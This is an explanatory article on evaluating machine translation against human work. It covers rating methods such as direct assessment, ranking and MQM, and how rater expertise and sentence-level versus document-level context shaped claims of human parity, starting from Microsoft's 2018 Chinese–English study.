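# How evaluators' expertise and context affect whether AI output appears to match or exceed human work

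## What human parity means and how translations are rated

Human parity is the claim that a machine's output is as good as the work of people doing the same task. A superhuman claim is that judges rated the machine's output significantly better than the human work. Testing either claim requires choosing the judges, how much of the material they see, and which human work to use for comparison. These choices affect the outcome. The same output can appear as good as professionals' work to one group of judges but clearly worse to a more expert group, or when the judges see more of the surrounding text.

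In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its researchers believed they had built the first system able to translate sentences of Chinese news into English "with the same quality and accuracy as a person". In the same announcement, the researchers said they did not consider machine translation a solved problem. Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, described the conditions as a best case because the language pair had a great deal of training data and the general news stories used fairly common vocabulary. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) presents the evidence, and the researchers released all of their rating data with it.

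Because the data were public, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) could repeat the comparison under different conditions. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, they found that professional translators preferred the human translations. The researchers attributed the weakness of the original evaluation to what the field then considered best practice, which Microsoft's team had followed, rather than to careless work by the team.

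Much of the practice came from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. WMT began in 2006 as a workshop and is best known for its shared tasks, in which the organizers give every participant the same source texts and collect human ratings of the translations. The Microsoft study used the 2017 Chinese-to-English news test, which has about 2,000 sentences from online newspapers. Some of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English. Each WMT test also comes with a reference, a human translation that can be compared with the machine's.

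The question has become more pressing since 2018. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human reference reached the top group of translations in only six of the 15 language pairs that people rated. Interpreting this result requires knowing how the ratings were produced. The task has long covered more than news, and it still relies on human ratings. WMT (2026) describes the current edition as a test of general translation ability that humans evaluate.

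### What raters judge

A translation can fail in accuracy or fluency. Accuracy, which older papers call adequacy, is how fully and correctly the translation conveys the meaning of the source. Fluency is how correct and natural it sounds in the target language. If a Chinese sentence reports that a minister denied a rumor, "The minister confirmed the rumor" is a fluent translation with the wrong meaning. "Minister did the rumor deny" is clumsy but conveys the right information.

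*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces this pair of concepts to a 1966 American report on machine translation, which called them "fidelity" and "intelligibility". In the first WMT campaign, in 2006, participants rated both qualities on five-point scales. Later work found that the two sets of scores correlated highly, and from 2017 the official WMT rating concentrated on accuracy. This made the ratings cheaper to collect, but it also meant that a translator who conveyed the same facts as the machine in better English could expect little explicit credit for the better writing.

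Each rating applies to a segment, which is usually a sentence or a paragraph. In the 2018 study, a segment was a single sentence. By 2025, WMT was aiming for segments of around 100 words, each containing one or more whole paragraphs.

Researchers ask people to rate translations, even though software can score thousands in seconds, because automatic scores can be misleading. Traditional automatic metrics compare a translation with a human reference. BLEU, for years the most common of them, measures how many short sequences of words the two have in common. But there are many correct ways to translate a sentence, and a good translation loses points if it uses different words from the reference. Hassan and colleagues used BLEU to score several systems against a reference that human editors had made by correcting the output of Google Translate. Google Translate scored 46.97 and Microsoft's best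 system scored 29.90, because the reference kept much of Google Translate's wording. When people rated the same translations, Google Translate came last.

### Direct assessment

In direct assessment, a rater sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100, usually by moving a slider. The rater compares the translation with either a human reference translation or the source text. WMT long supplied a reference, so raters needed to know only the target language. Showing the source text instead requires bilingual raters but prevents a poor reference from lowering a good translation's score. Läubli and colleagues consider the source-based version more reliable overall, and Microsoft's team used it.

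People use a 100-point scale in different ways. Some rarely go below 70, and others spread their scores over the whole range. To make the scores comparable, the analyst standardizes them separately for each rater:

z = (score − rater's mean score) ÷ rater's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a rater's scores spread around the mean. If a lenient rater with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5 gives a translation 85, and a strict rater with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 gives it 70, both scores become z = 1, because each is one standard deviation above that rater's mean. The analyst then averages the z-scores of all the segments each system translated and ranks the systems by these averages.

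The averages only have meaning within one campaign. A z-score of 0.2 means that a system did somewhat better than the typical translation those raters saw, and a weaker set of competitors would raise it. For this reason, Hassan and colleagues declined to compare raw scores across campaigns. Standardizing also corrects only for how a rater uses the scale, not for errors the rater never noticed, which matters a good deal for questions of expertise. If a whole group of raters overlooks the same kind of mistake, their z-scores will agree but will all be too high for the translation that contains it.

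### Relative ranking

The older WMT method, official from 2008 until 2016, was relative ranking. Raters see two or more translations of the same source and put them in order, with ties allowed. Läubli and colleagues note that raters agree more with one another, and with their own earlier answers, when they rank translations than when they score them on an absolute scale.

To compare one human translation with one machine translation, researchers set ties aside and count how often raters chose each version. If raters had no real preference, their choices would split roughly evenly, so a statistical test checks whether the actual split is too uneven to be plausibly due to chance. With three or more translations, researchers can use a method such as TrueSkill, which infers a score for each one from its wins and losses.

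Ranking doesn't record the size of the difference between translations. Suppose translation A is very slightly better than B in 60 sentences out of 100, but badly distorts the meaning in the other 40. A wins the ranking by 60 to 40. Under direct assessment, if A leads by 2 points in each of the 60 sentences and trails by 50 in each of the rest, its average score is almost 19 points lower than B's. Both results are correct, but ranking measures how often one translation is better, while direct assessment also measures by how much. A reader who learns only that raters "preferred" one text therefore needs to know which method the researchers used.

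### Counting errors with MQM

Unlike either of these methods, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) records why a rater liked or disliked a translation. Raters mark each error in the text and give it a category and a severity, and a weighted sum of the errors determines the score. Freitag and colleagues adapted this framework for general machine translation, reasoning that any score or ranking already depends on the errors a rater notices, even if no one records them.

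Their accuracy category covers mistranslations, omissions, additions and text left in the source language. Fluency covers grammar, spelling, punctuation and similar problems. Other categories cover terminology, style and local conventions such as the format of names and dates. Raters judge severity separately. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact. Raters can also log a neutral remark, such as a personal preference, which carries no penalty.

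| Type of error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Translation too garbled for separate errors to be identifiable | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error, except punctuation | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

If a rater finds one mistranslated word that changes the meaning, one awkward phrase and one misspelling, the segment has one major error and two minor ones, so it scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If two other raters give it 5 and 6, its final score is the average, 6. Lower scores are better, the reverse of direct assessment, and a flawless segment scores 0. Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, which keeps a long, bad passage from dominating the result and makes 25 the worst possible score.

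The weights involve some judgment. The MQM standard's recommended weighting counted a major error as ten minor ones. Freitag and colleagues tried every weight from 1 to 10 on resampled data and settled on 5, because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell them apart. A hospital translating drug labels might reasonably want a steeper penalty for major errors. MQM would let the hospital apply one after the rating is done, since the marked errors can be recounted.

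MQM is slow and requires trained raters, so WMT has switched to a simpler related method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for most language pairs. In ESA, raters mark major and minor errors and then score the segment from 0 to 100. In 2025, according to Kocmi and colleagues, professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the language pairs with human ratings, and the other two were rated with MQM.

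### Two definitions of parity

Hassan and colleagues began with the intuitive definition that a machine has achieved human parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human's. But this definition leaves most of an experiment's design open, including how many sentences the person should read and what to conclude if the machine's translation is better for one sentence and worse for the next.

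Under Hassan and colleagues' second definition, a machine has achieved human parity if the scores people give its translations of a test set show no statistically significant difference from those they give the corresponding human translations. They chose this definition because they considered it a "fair and principled way" to treat the question. It extends the idea from one sentence to a whole test set, allows for variation in quality between sentences, and can be checked with a standard statistical test. They used the common 5 percent threshold, which counts a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time.

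Under the first definition, a person judges two translations to be equivalent. The second requires only that a test find no significant difference, and the less data the test has, the more likely it is to miss a real one. The second definition also depends on a particular test set and a particular set of human translations, as Hassan and colleagues say. They were less explicit that it depends on who does the rating. The definition refers to "human quality scores" but does not require the raters to know anything about translation.

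### The 2018 study

The Microsoft system combined several neural networks. Each network produced a list of candidate translations for a sentence, and another program picked the best one. The team entered three versions, Combo-4, Combo-5 and Combo-6, which differed in which networks they used.

The team did not trust the reference translation supplied by WMT, which was known to contain errors. They had observed that crowdsourced translators often run the text through an online translator first, and that many know one of the two languages only slightly. So they ordered two new sets of translations from vendors. Translators produced the first from scratch, with instructions not to use online translation, and editors produced the second by correcting Google Translate's output. The original WMT reference stayed in the comparison as a third human version. Three other machine systems brought the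 total to nine. These were Microsoft's and Google's public translators and Sogou, the winner of the 2017 WMT task.

The raters were bilingual crowd workers, though Microsoft's announcement called them "bilingual language consultants". They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation, without the surrounding article, and used the 0-to-100 slider to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning of the source. They did not rate fluency separately. The study was double-blind in that the developers had no access to the new human translations while they built the systems.

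Crowd workers earn more by working faster, and some will click through a task without reading. To catch them, the team mixed in translations that it had deliberately damaged and excluded the ratings of any worker who failed to score these lower than the intact versions. The team also had three people score each item and collected scores for all nine systems on every segment, so that no system was judged on easier sentences than the others. These checks are good at removing inattentive raters, but they are much less useful for showing whether an attentive rater can tell a decent translation from an excellent one, because noticing a badly damaged sentence takes very little skill.

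The team ran six campaigns, each with 15 raters who spent about two hours on the work. Three campaigns used the same sample of sentences, to test whether the ratings were stable, and three used new samples. Together they produced at least 25,200 scores. The repeats were a limited check because the team let raters take part more than once and nearly all did, so those three rounds largely measured whether the same people would give the same answers again.

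The main result pools those three repeated rounds. Systems are grouped so that every system in a higher group scored significantly better than every system in a lower one. Systems that the test could not separate in this way share a group.

| Group | Translation | Mean score | Mean z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combo-6 (Microsoft research system) | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| 1 | Human translation from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 |
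| 1 | Combo-5 (Microsoft research system) | 68.9 | 0.216 |
| 1 | Combo-4 (Microsoft research system) | 68.6 | 0.211 |
| 2 | Google Translate output with human corrections | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| 3 | Sogou | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| 3 | Original WMT human reference | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| 4 | Microsoft's public translator | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| 4 | Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 |

The scores of the best machine system and the new human translation differ by half a point, or 0.017 on the standardized scale, which counts as parity under the second definition. The original WMT reference, also produced by people, scored 6.4 points below the new one. If the team had used only the original reference, they would have concluded that their system outperformed humans. They do state that it significantly exceeds crowdsourced, non-professional translation.

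The machine has a narrow lead in the pooled results, but a human translation had the highest average z-score in five of the six individual campaigns. The machine's lead comes from the first round, where all three Combo systems finished above the human translator. None of the human leads over the research systems was significant, so by the study's rule each campaign ended in a tie.

Hassan and colleagues wrote that parity in their sense does not imply that the machine outperforms the human benchmark or that its translations are free of errors. They also did not claim that the result would apply to other languages or kinds of text. When they inspected 500 sentences from Combo-6, they found incorrect words in 7.6 percent, grammatical errors in 6.3 percent, missing words in 5.5 percent and problems with names in 4.4 percent. They did not publish the same count for the human translations, so readers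 cannot tell from these figures whether a professional would have made fewer or less serious mistakes.

Läubli and colleagues object that crowd workers may miss subtle errors and that some mistakes can't be seen when sentences are shown without the rest of the article. They also object that half of the Chinese text had been translated from English, and that the result depends on the quality of the human translations. Two further objections are that a question about accuracy alone leaves out how well a translation reads, and that a test on a limited number of distinct sentences may miss a real difference.

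## How professional translators judge differently from other raters

Raters can penalize only the errors they notice. If a human translator and a machine make the same kinds of mistakes, untrained raters will overrate both. If the machine's mistakes are harder to spot, they will overrate the machine more and may even prefer the worse translation.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a human translation of an article has two obvious errors, such as misspelled names, and two subtle ones, such as words whose meaning is close but wrong. The machine translation has one obvious error and four subtle ones. If all the errors are equally serious, the human translation is better, with four errors against five. Now suppose raters notice 90 percent of the obvious errors and a share s of the subtle ones. On average, they will count:

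human: 0.9 × 2 + 2s = 1.8 + 2s

machine: 0.9 × 1 + 4s = 0.9 + 4s

The machine translation appears to have 2s − 0.9 more errors than the human translation, where s is the share of subtle errors a rater catches. This is negative when s is below 0.45, so raters who catch fewer than 45 percent of the subtle errors will think the machine translation is better.

| Share of subtle errors noticed | Errors counted in human text | Errors counted in machine text |
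|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 45% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 4.1 |

Hiring more raters of the same kind would not fix this. A thousand people who each notice a fifth of the subtle errors will still average 2.2 and 1.7, only more precisely. With enough raters, the difference would become statistically significant, and the researchers could use it to claim that the worse translation was superhuman.

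The reversal depends on the machine making fewer obvious errors than the human. If it made three errors of each kind, its apparent excess of errors over the human's would be 0.9 + s, which is positive for any s. Raters who missed the subtle errors would then underestimate the human translator's lead but still see it. Whether expertise matters in practice therefore depends on how many more errors professionals notice than other raters do, and on whether those additional errors are the machine's or the human's.

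### Re-rating Microsoft's translations

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) used Microsoft's released data to compare two professional translators with three non-experts. The non-experts were language-technology researchers, a group WMT has often used as raters, whereas the original study had used crowd workers. All five ranked three translations of each sentence: Microsoft's new human translation, the output of its best research system and the output of Google Translate. They could also see the Chinese sentences immediately before and after.

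The main comparison covers 299 sentences from 41 articles originally written in Chinese. The team used TrueSkill to turn the rankings into scores, where higher is better.

| Translation | Professional translators | Language-technology researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.247 | 1.324 |
| Microsoft research system | 1.197 | 0.940 |
| Google Translate | −3.461 | −2.268 |

The translators and the researchers both ranked the human translation first. Its lead over Microsoft's system was statistically significant among the translators (1.05 points) but not among the researchers (0.38 points). If the lack of a significant difference counts as human parity, the system reached parity by the researchers' rankings but not by the translators'.

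Some of this narrowing could be noise, because raters who choose partly at random pull all the scores toward one another. The researchers' scores for Google Translate were also less extreme, as noise would predict. But the human lead shrank more than the rest of the scale, from about 18 percent of the distance between the best and worst translations in the translators' scores to about 11 percent in the researchers'. This fits the idea that the researchers could recognize a poor translation but had more trouble telling a good one from a better one. The evidence is only suggestive, because a significant result in one small group and a non-significant one in another do not prove that the groups differ.

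The team also measured how often raters agreed, using a statistic called kappa that corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. A rater comparing two translations can prefer either one or call a tie, so suppose two raters would agree a third of the time by chance. If they actually agree on half of the comparisons, their kappa is (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.25. The translators' kappa was 0.254, which on this assumption would mean they agreed about half the time. The researchers' kappa was 0.130, which would mean they agreed about 42 percent of the time.

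Those figures cover the first 18 articles because one researcher rated only those. Across all 49 articles in the experiment, the translators' kappa was 0.265, against 0.196 for the two researchers who finished. The translators still agreed with one another more than the researchers did, but by a smaller margin than on the first 18 articles.

All three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the two translators was a native speaker of English. Someone who grew up speaking English may notice an odd English phrase without any training in translation. With only two translators, the experiment can't separate the effect of native language from the effect of translation training.

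Two examples suggest what the non-experts let pass. One, from an article outside the main sample, described the renovation of a loft in downtown Los Angeles (DTLA). The human version, "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", leaves out the loft and sounds as if the building itself had been redesigned. Microsoft's system produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Both translators ranked the human version lower, while one of the three non-expert researchers considered the two equally good. In the other example, about an event at a library, both translators again ranked the human version below Microsoft's, and two researchers called it a tie. Toral and colleagues conclude that non-experts may be more tolerant of errors. This tolerance helps whichever side makes more of the errors they overlook, which in these examples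 was the human translator rather than Microsoft's system.

### Crowd workers and professionals on the same scale

Freitag and colleagues ran a much larger test with translations from the 2020 WMT campaign. It covered 1,418 segments translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English, each in ten versions. People wrote three of the German versions and two of the English ones. Crowd workers and professional translators separately scored the versions from 0, for nonsense, to 6, for perfect meaning and grammar. Both groups could see the source text and scroll through the whole document. All raters were native speakers of the language they were judging, so native language cannot explain the differences between the groups.

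A separate team of professionals then marked errors in the same translations using MQM. The table shows five of the ten Chinese-to-English versions, with each one's rank among the ten in parentheses. Lower MQM scores are better.

| Translation | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM, other professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
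| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

The crowd ranked Human B seventh, while the professionals ranked it second. Both professional teams ranked the crowd's favorite, a machine system, seventh. However, the crowd's top seven translations were within 0.08 points of one another, so new crowd ratings might well change their order. It is safer to conclude that the crowd could hardly tell these translations apart than that it preferred the machines.

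For English to German, the crowd ranked two human translations first and second, but saw only a small gap between people and machines. It gave the best human translation 5.31 and the best machine translation 5.11. The professionals gave the same human translation a similar score, 5.16, but gave the machine translation only 3.95, more than a point lower than the crowd did. Going by the invented example, this would happen if most of the errors that only professionals notice were in the machine translation.

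The crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. Extra ratings make an average more stable, which could explain why the crowd's ranking was more erratic. But they probably wouldn't lower the machine's average by a point while leaving the human average almost unchanged.

Human B came last of the nine Chinese-to-English translations in WMT's own 2020 ranking, which looks even more dramatic, but WMT's results isolate the effect of expertise less well. Its crowd workers judged the English against a human reference instead of the Chinese source, so a good translation could lose points for departing from the reference. They used a scale from 0 to 100, and different systems were rated on different sets of documents. After WMT removed unreliable raters, fewer than one rating per segment remained on average. For English to German, the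 raters were a mixture of researchers and translators, who saw the source. Any of these differences could have changed the order, whereas the crowd workers and professionals recruited by Freitag and colleagues used the same scale and saw the text presented in the same way.

Besides missing errors in machine translations, non-expert raters may penalize human translators for wording that is good but not literal. Linguists produced one of the German translations by paraphrasing an existing human translation as heavily as they could, changing its words and sentence structures. The crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine systems, and WMT's raters ranked it last of ten. The professionals ranked it third, behind the other two human translations but ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues infer that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

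### Students and professionals on literary translation

Free translation is especially common in literature, and large language models have made machine translation much stronger since 2020. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) compared published translations of novels and stories between English, German and Chinese with the output of nine machine systems. Four students of linguistics or translation and four professional translators rated overall quality from 0 to 6, including how well each translation conveyed the style and feeling of the original.

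The students scored the human translation higher than the leading machine systems in 42.5 percent of segments, and the professionals did so in 94.4 percent. The student figure includes German-to-Chinese translations, which no professional rated. On the three language pairs both groups rated, the students' average rises to about 48 percent, still roughly half the professionals' figure.

As in the English-to-German test, students and professionals differed mainly in how they rated the machine translations. Both groups gave the human translations an average of 5.0, but GPT-4o, the best machine system, averaged 4.6 among students and 3.2 among professionals.

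Some of the students' error marks show why they might undervalue a human translator. In one passage, the translator replaced "griffins" with a general Chinese word for monsters, because griffins have no cultural significance for Chinese readers. A student marked this as an accuracy error. Another student objected when a Chinese translator changed a German "Latin school" to a type of school familiar to Chinese readers. Zhang and colleagues regard both changes as deliberate adaptations. A translator might defend them, but a reader who wanted to know exactly what the German novelist wrote could reasonably agree with the student.

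The students did far better, by the researchers' standard, when they had the simpler task of picking the best and worst of four or five translations. They preferred the human one in 82.1 percent of cases. On the 0-to-6 scale, raters could give two translations the same score, and a tie did not count as a preference for the human text. The students evidently noticed differences that they had not expressed in their scores. Asking for a direct choice may therefore make up for some of what raters lack in expertise, although researchers can't learn from it how large the difference is or what caused it.

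The exact size of the gap between students and professionals is also uncertain. The students scored output from all the systems, including some very weak ones, while the professionals saw samples from only the strongest. After reading many bad translations, a student may give every decent one a high mark. The two groups also received different instructions for marking errors. With only four raters in each group, one unusual rater could shift its average considerably.

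Zhang and colleagues also assumed that experienced human translators outperform machines, and judged each rating method by how often it ranked the human translations higher. The 94.4 percent figure shows that the professionals preferred published translations, but it doesn't prove that those translations were better.

### Giving both groups the same task

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, came closer to changing only the raters. They had people mark every error in 600 English-to-Russian translations, mostly by machines, from recent WMT campaigns. One group consisted of professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview. The other consisted of native Russian speakers with advanced English, who needed no translation qualifications or experience. Both groups used the same procedure and training materials, and saw two translations of each source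 text side by side.

The team then took the errors that one professional had marked and measured how many a different rater also found. The WMT column shows the results for the raters in the original campaigns, who used the simpler ESA method.

| | Professional translators | Trained non-translators | WMT raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of professionals' marked errors found | 46.8% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
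| Share of severe errors found | 65.3% | 55.7% | 26.6% |
| Share of own marks that matched a professional's | 44.3% | 47.1% | 61.9% |

The trained non-translators missed more errors than the professionals did, including severe ones. A slightly larger share of the errors they marked matched a professional's, so they were not marking more imaginary errors. They agreed with a professional about which of two translations was better in 68.0 percent of pairs, while two professionals agreed in 75.3 percent.

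But these non-translators still found about 84 percent as many errors as a professional did, and more than three times as many as the WMT raters. Careful selection, training and working conditions can evidently make a large difference even among people who aren't translators. An earlier test of English-to-Russian translation in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) fits this pattern. In-house non-translators marked 3.34 errors per segment, while WMT's raters marked 0.65 under a nearly identical procedure.

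*Beyond Prompts* does not fully isolate the effect of expertise. The professionals spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment and the non-translators spent 5, so some of the difference may come from time rather than skill. Professionals also supplied the list of errors that everyone else had to find. If translators learn to object to the same things, another translator will match that list more easily, whether or not those things bother ordinary readers.

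A much smaller study suggests that being a native speaker does not replace training. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), three people rated 50 machine translations into Kokborok, a language of northeastern India. A linguist and a researcher who was also a native speaker agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.67. Agreement with the third rater, a native speaker without such training, was only 0.13. This is one person's result, and disagreeing with the other two doesn't make that person wrong, but it shows why describing a rater only as a "native speaker" is incomplete.

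### How far experts can be trusted

In the English-to-Russian comparison, even a second professional found only 46.8 percent of the errors that the first had marked in the same translation. Overlap was also low in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), which compares separate rounds of human error marking. Its best result was 0.51, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap.

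Some of this disagreement is a matter of judgment, but professionals also miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators rechecked translations in which they had already marked the errors. They deleted about a tenth of their original marks and added new ones equal to 30 percent of the original number for Chinese to English and 41 percent for English to German. Their first pass had therefore caught only about 75 and 69 percent, respectively, of the errors they finally accepted. When they checked a colleague's work instead, they added marks equal to 59 and 55 percent of the original number.

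The extra marks appear to be mostly real errors, because separate groups of raters agreed with one another more after this second look. A few professionals were less careful. When the researchers planted false error marks, most raters deleted or changed most of them, but one English-to-German rater left 78.8 percent untouched.

In terms of the invented example, s is below 1 for experts too. If the errors professionals overlook are mainly the machine's, even their ratings understate the human lead. The experiment doesn't show whether the overlooked errors came from the machine or the human translators, so professionals' ratings could also overstate that lead.

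Experts who disagree about individual segments can still compare translators reliably, because the comparison averages scores over many segments and random disagreements tend to cancel out. The two professional teams in the study by Freitag and colleagues produced similar overall rankings, even though their scores for individual segments had a correlation of only about 0.5. Averaging does not correct for a kind of error that a whole crowd of raters overlooks, so such errors distort a comparison more than low agreement among experts does.

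Averaging scores across raters requires a design that keeps differences in severity from favoring some translations over others. In the Chinese-to-English MQM ratings, the most lenient of the six professionals gave an average of 3.50 penalty points per segment, and the most severe gave 6.27. That difference is larger than the gap between the best human and machine translations. If a severe rater had judged only the human texts and a lenient one only the machine's, the human translations would have lost their lead. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each rater judge all ten versions of a document, so that a rater's severity affected every version.

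A reliable result also takes many ratings. The team estimated that closely reproducing its ranking of systems would require about 950 expert ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. Two or three experts can provide that many if they work for long enough, but the result will still depend on their individual habits.

### When a crowd is good enough

Popov and colleagues put the cost of rating 10,000 segments once at about $48,900 for professional translators and $6,500 for the trained non-translators. Researchers had also published evidence that cheaper raters were adequate. Läubli and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Chris Callison-Burch, which found that the combined judgments of bilingual crowd workers were very similar to those of machine translation developers. They also cite a 2017 paper by Yvette Graham and others, which concluded from 2012 WMT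 data that crowd workers can evaluate translation systems if researchers control the quality of the ratings.

Läubli and colleagues reply that both studies used older and weaker systems, and that developers aren't usually professional translators, so matching them is not a very demanding standard. The arithmetic of the invented example supports the first point. If the machine translation had ten obvious errors instead of one, its apparent excess would be 7.2 + 2s, so even raters who noticed no subtle errors would see that it was much worse. The same crowd can therefore be adequate for judging weak systems and become misleading as the systems improve.

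Quality control makes non-experts' ratings more consistent, but crowd workers are still worse than professional translators at detecting subtle errors, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025). In 2017, Sheila Castilho and others compared crowd workers with translators across 11 languages. Läubli and colleagues report that the crowd workers gave machine output higher marks for both accuracy and fluency, and changed very little when asked to correct it.

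### Whether translators favor their own profession

Even if these differences are real, the experts may not be right. Professional raters may prefer human translations because they follow familiar conventions, the same ones the raters learned themselves. Translators also have an interest in concluding that machines can't do their job. Freitag and colleagues hid who produced each text, which prevents open favoritism, but a translator may still recognize a fellow professional's style.

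The MQM ratings suggest that professional taste is not the main reason for the human lead, since most of the gap comes from accuracy errors rather than style. For English to German, machine translations received about 1.58 more penalty points per segment than the two standard human translations, and accuracy errors account for roughly two-thirds of that difference. For Chinese to English, the share is over 70 percent. Awkward style accounts for about a tenth of the German gap and only 3 percent of the Chinese one. Raters still have to decide what counts as a mistranslation, but that decision leaves less room for taste than a complaint about awkward phrasing does.

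The professionals also penalized translations for adding or leaving out words, even though human translators sometimes do this to make a sentence read better. In the Chinese-to-English texts, the human translations lost more points than the machine translations for both additions and omissions.

In at least one recent case, professionals preferred machine translations to the official human one. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) compares five English versions of Japanese company texts. Two bilingual evaluators, recruited as professional translators or specialists in language and culture, ranked the versions without knowing which was which. They placed the official translation last, mainly because of its style, and preferred versions from language models. The evaluators had a written description of the translation's purpose, and some of the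 models had worked from the same description. The official translators may have had different instructions, so the result is weak evidence about who translates better in general. But it is evidence against the idea that professionals will choose a human translation whatever its quality.

Training in translation is only one kind of expertise. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, asked translators and linguists to correct French machine translations of scientific abstracts about language technology, and compared their corrections with those of researchers in that field. The two groups' corrections differed significantly, especially in terminology and fluency. The participants were editing rather than rating, but raters face a similar difficulty. A translator who doesn't know the correct technical term may accept a wrong one, while a scientist who does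 know it may still accept a clumsy sentence.

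## Judging single sentences and judging whole documents

Even an expert can't identify some translation errors from a single sentence. The French sentence "Elle est en retard" means "She is late" after a sentence about a woman, but "It is late" after a sentence about a delivery. A rater who sees the sentence alone has to accept either translation.

Microsoft's raters judged single sentences in random order, as WMT's raters did at the time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, give two reasons for this practice. It was cheaper, because raters make far fewer judgments per hour when they must read a whole article first. Machine translation systems also handled each sentence separately, so neighboring sentences fit together well only by chance, and rewarding this would have made comparisons between systems less reliable. Human translators, however,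 read the whole article and deliberately make its sentences fit together. Raters who see the sentences separately can't give credit for that.

### Errors that a single sentence can hide

Names are a common example. One article in Microsoft's test was about a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. In the same six sentences, Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who knows Chinese might object to "Twitter" even in a single sentence, but "WeChat Move" looks acceptable until the rater sees the other names. Someone reading the English article could easily think it was about three apps.

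In their 2020 recommendations, Läubli and colleagues describe an article about a festival in Hong Kong. The machine translation system translated the festival's name as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next, while the human translator used one name for both. A rater who reads only the second English sentence has no particular reason to suspect that the name is wrong.

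Pronouns cause similar trouble. A Chinese article about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, mentions her family and parents without a gendered pronoun, so an English translator has to supply "her". Microsoft's system wrote "his family" in one place and "their parents" in another. A rater can't tell that "his" is wrong without knowing who Zhang Binbin is.

Some words are ambiguous without context. Castilho (2022), in *How Much Context Span is Enough?*, gives the example of a narrator who writes "I LOST IT", which could mean losing an object or losing control. A translation can also connect sentences wrongly. Suppose an article reports that a company's profits fell and then that it hired 200 people, and the source leaves the connection implicit. "It therefore hired 200 people" and "It nevertheless hired 200 people" are both acceptable on their own, but only "nevertheless" makes sense after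 a fall in profits. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk noticed that the human translator chose such connecting words more appropriately than the machine did.

Rating sentences separately can also penalize a human translator for good work. In *Transforming machine translation*, Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020) point out that a translator may move a detail from one sentence to the next. A rater who sees the two sentences separately will find an omission in one and an addition in the other, although the translation as a whole has lost nothing.

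The frequency of these errors is harder to establish. One of the researchers behind the 2020 recommendations, a native speaker of both languages, checked 150 sentences in context without knowing who had translated them. Twelve of the machine's sentences and six of the human translator's had an error that only the wider context revealed and that fitted no other category. This difference was not statistically significant. These counts are probably too low, because inconsistent names went into a separate category for errors in names, which affected 30 machine sentences and 16 human ones.

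### The experiment with whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested whether context changed how evaluators judged Microsoft's system. They compared its best output, Combo-6, with the new human translation that had tied with it in the original study, using only articles first written in Chinese, which averaged about eight sentences.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. Raters judged either accuracy or fluency, and each rater judged both single sentences and whole articles, but never the same text in both forms. Accuracy raters saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Fluency raters saw only the English translations and chose the one in better English. Both groups could call a tie.

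Each condition had four professional translators with at least three years' experience. Each translator judged 50 articles and 104 sentences, plus a few nonsense items in which the researchers had shuffled most of the words in one translation. One fluency rater did poorly on these items, so the researchers discarded that rater's article judgments and recruited a replacement. The remaining raters missed only 1 of 40 nonsense articles and 5 of 128 nonsense sentences, each time by calling a tie.

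| Judgment | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

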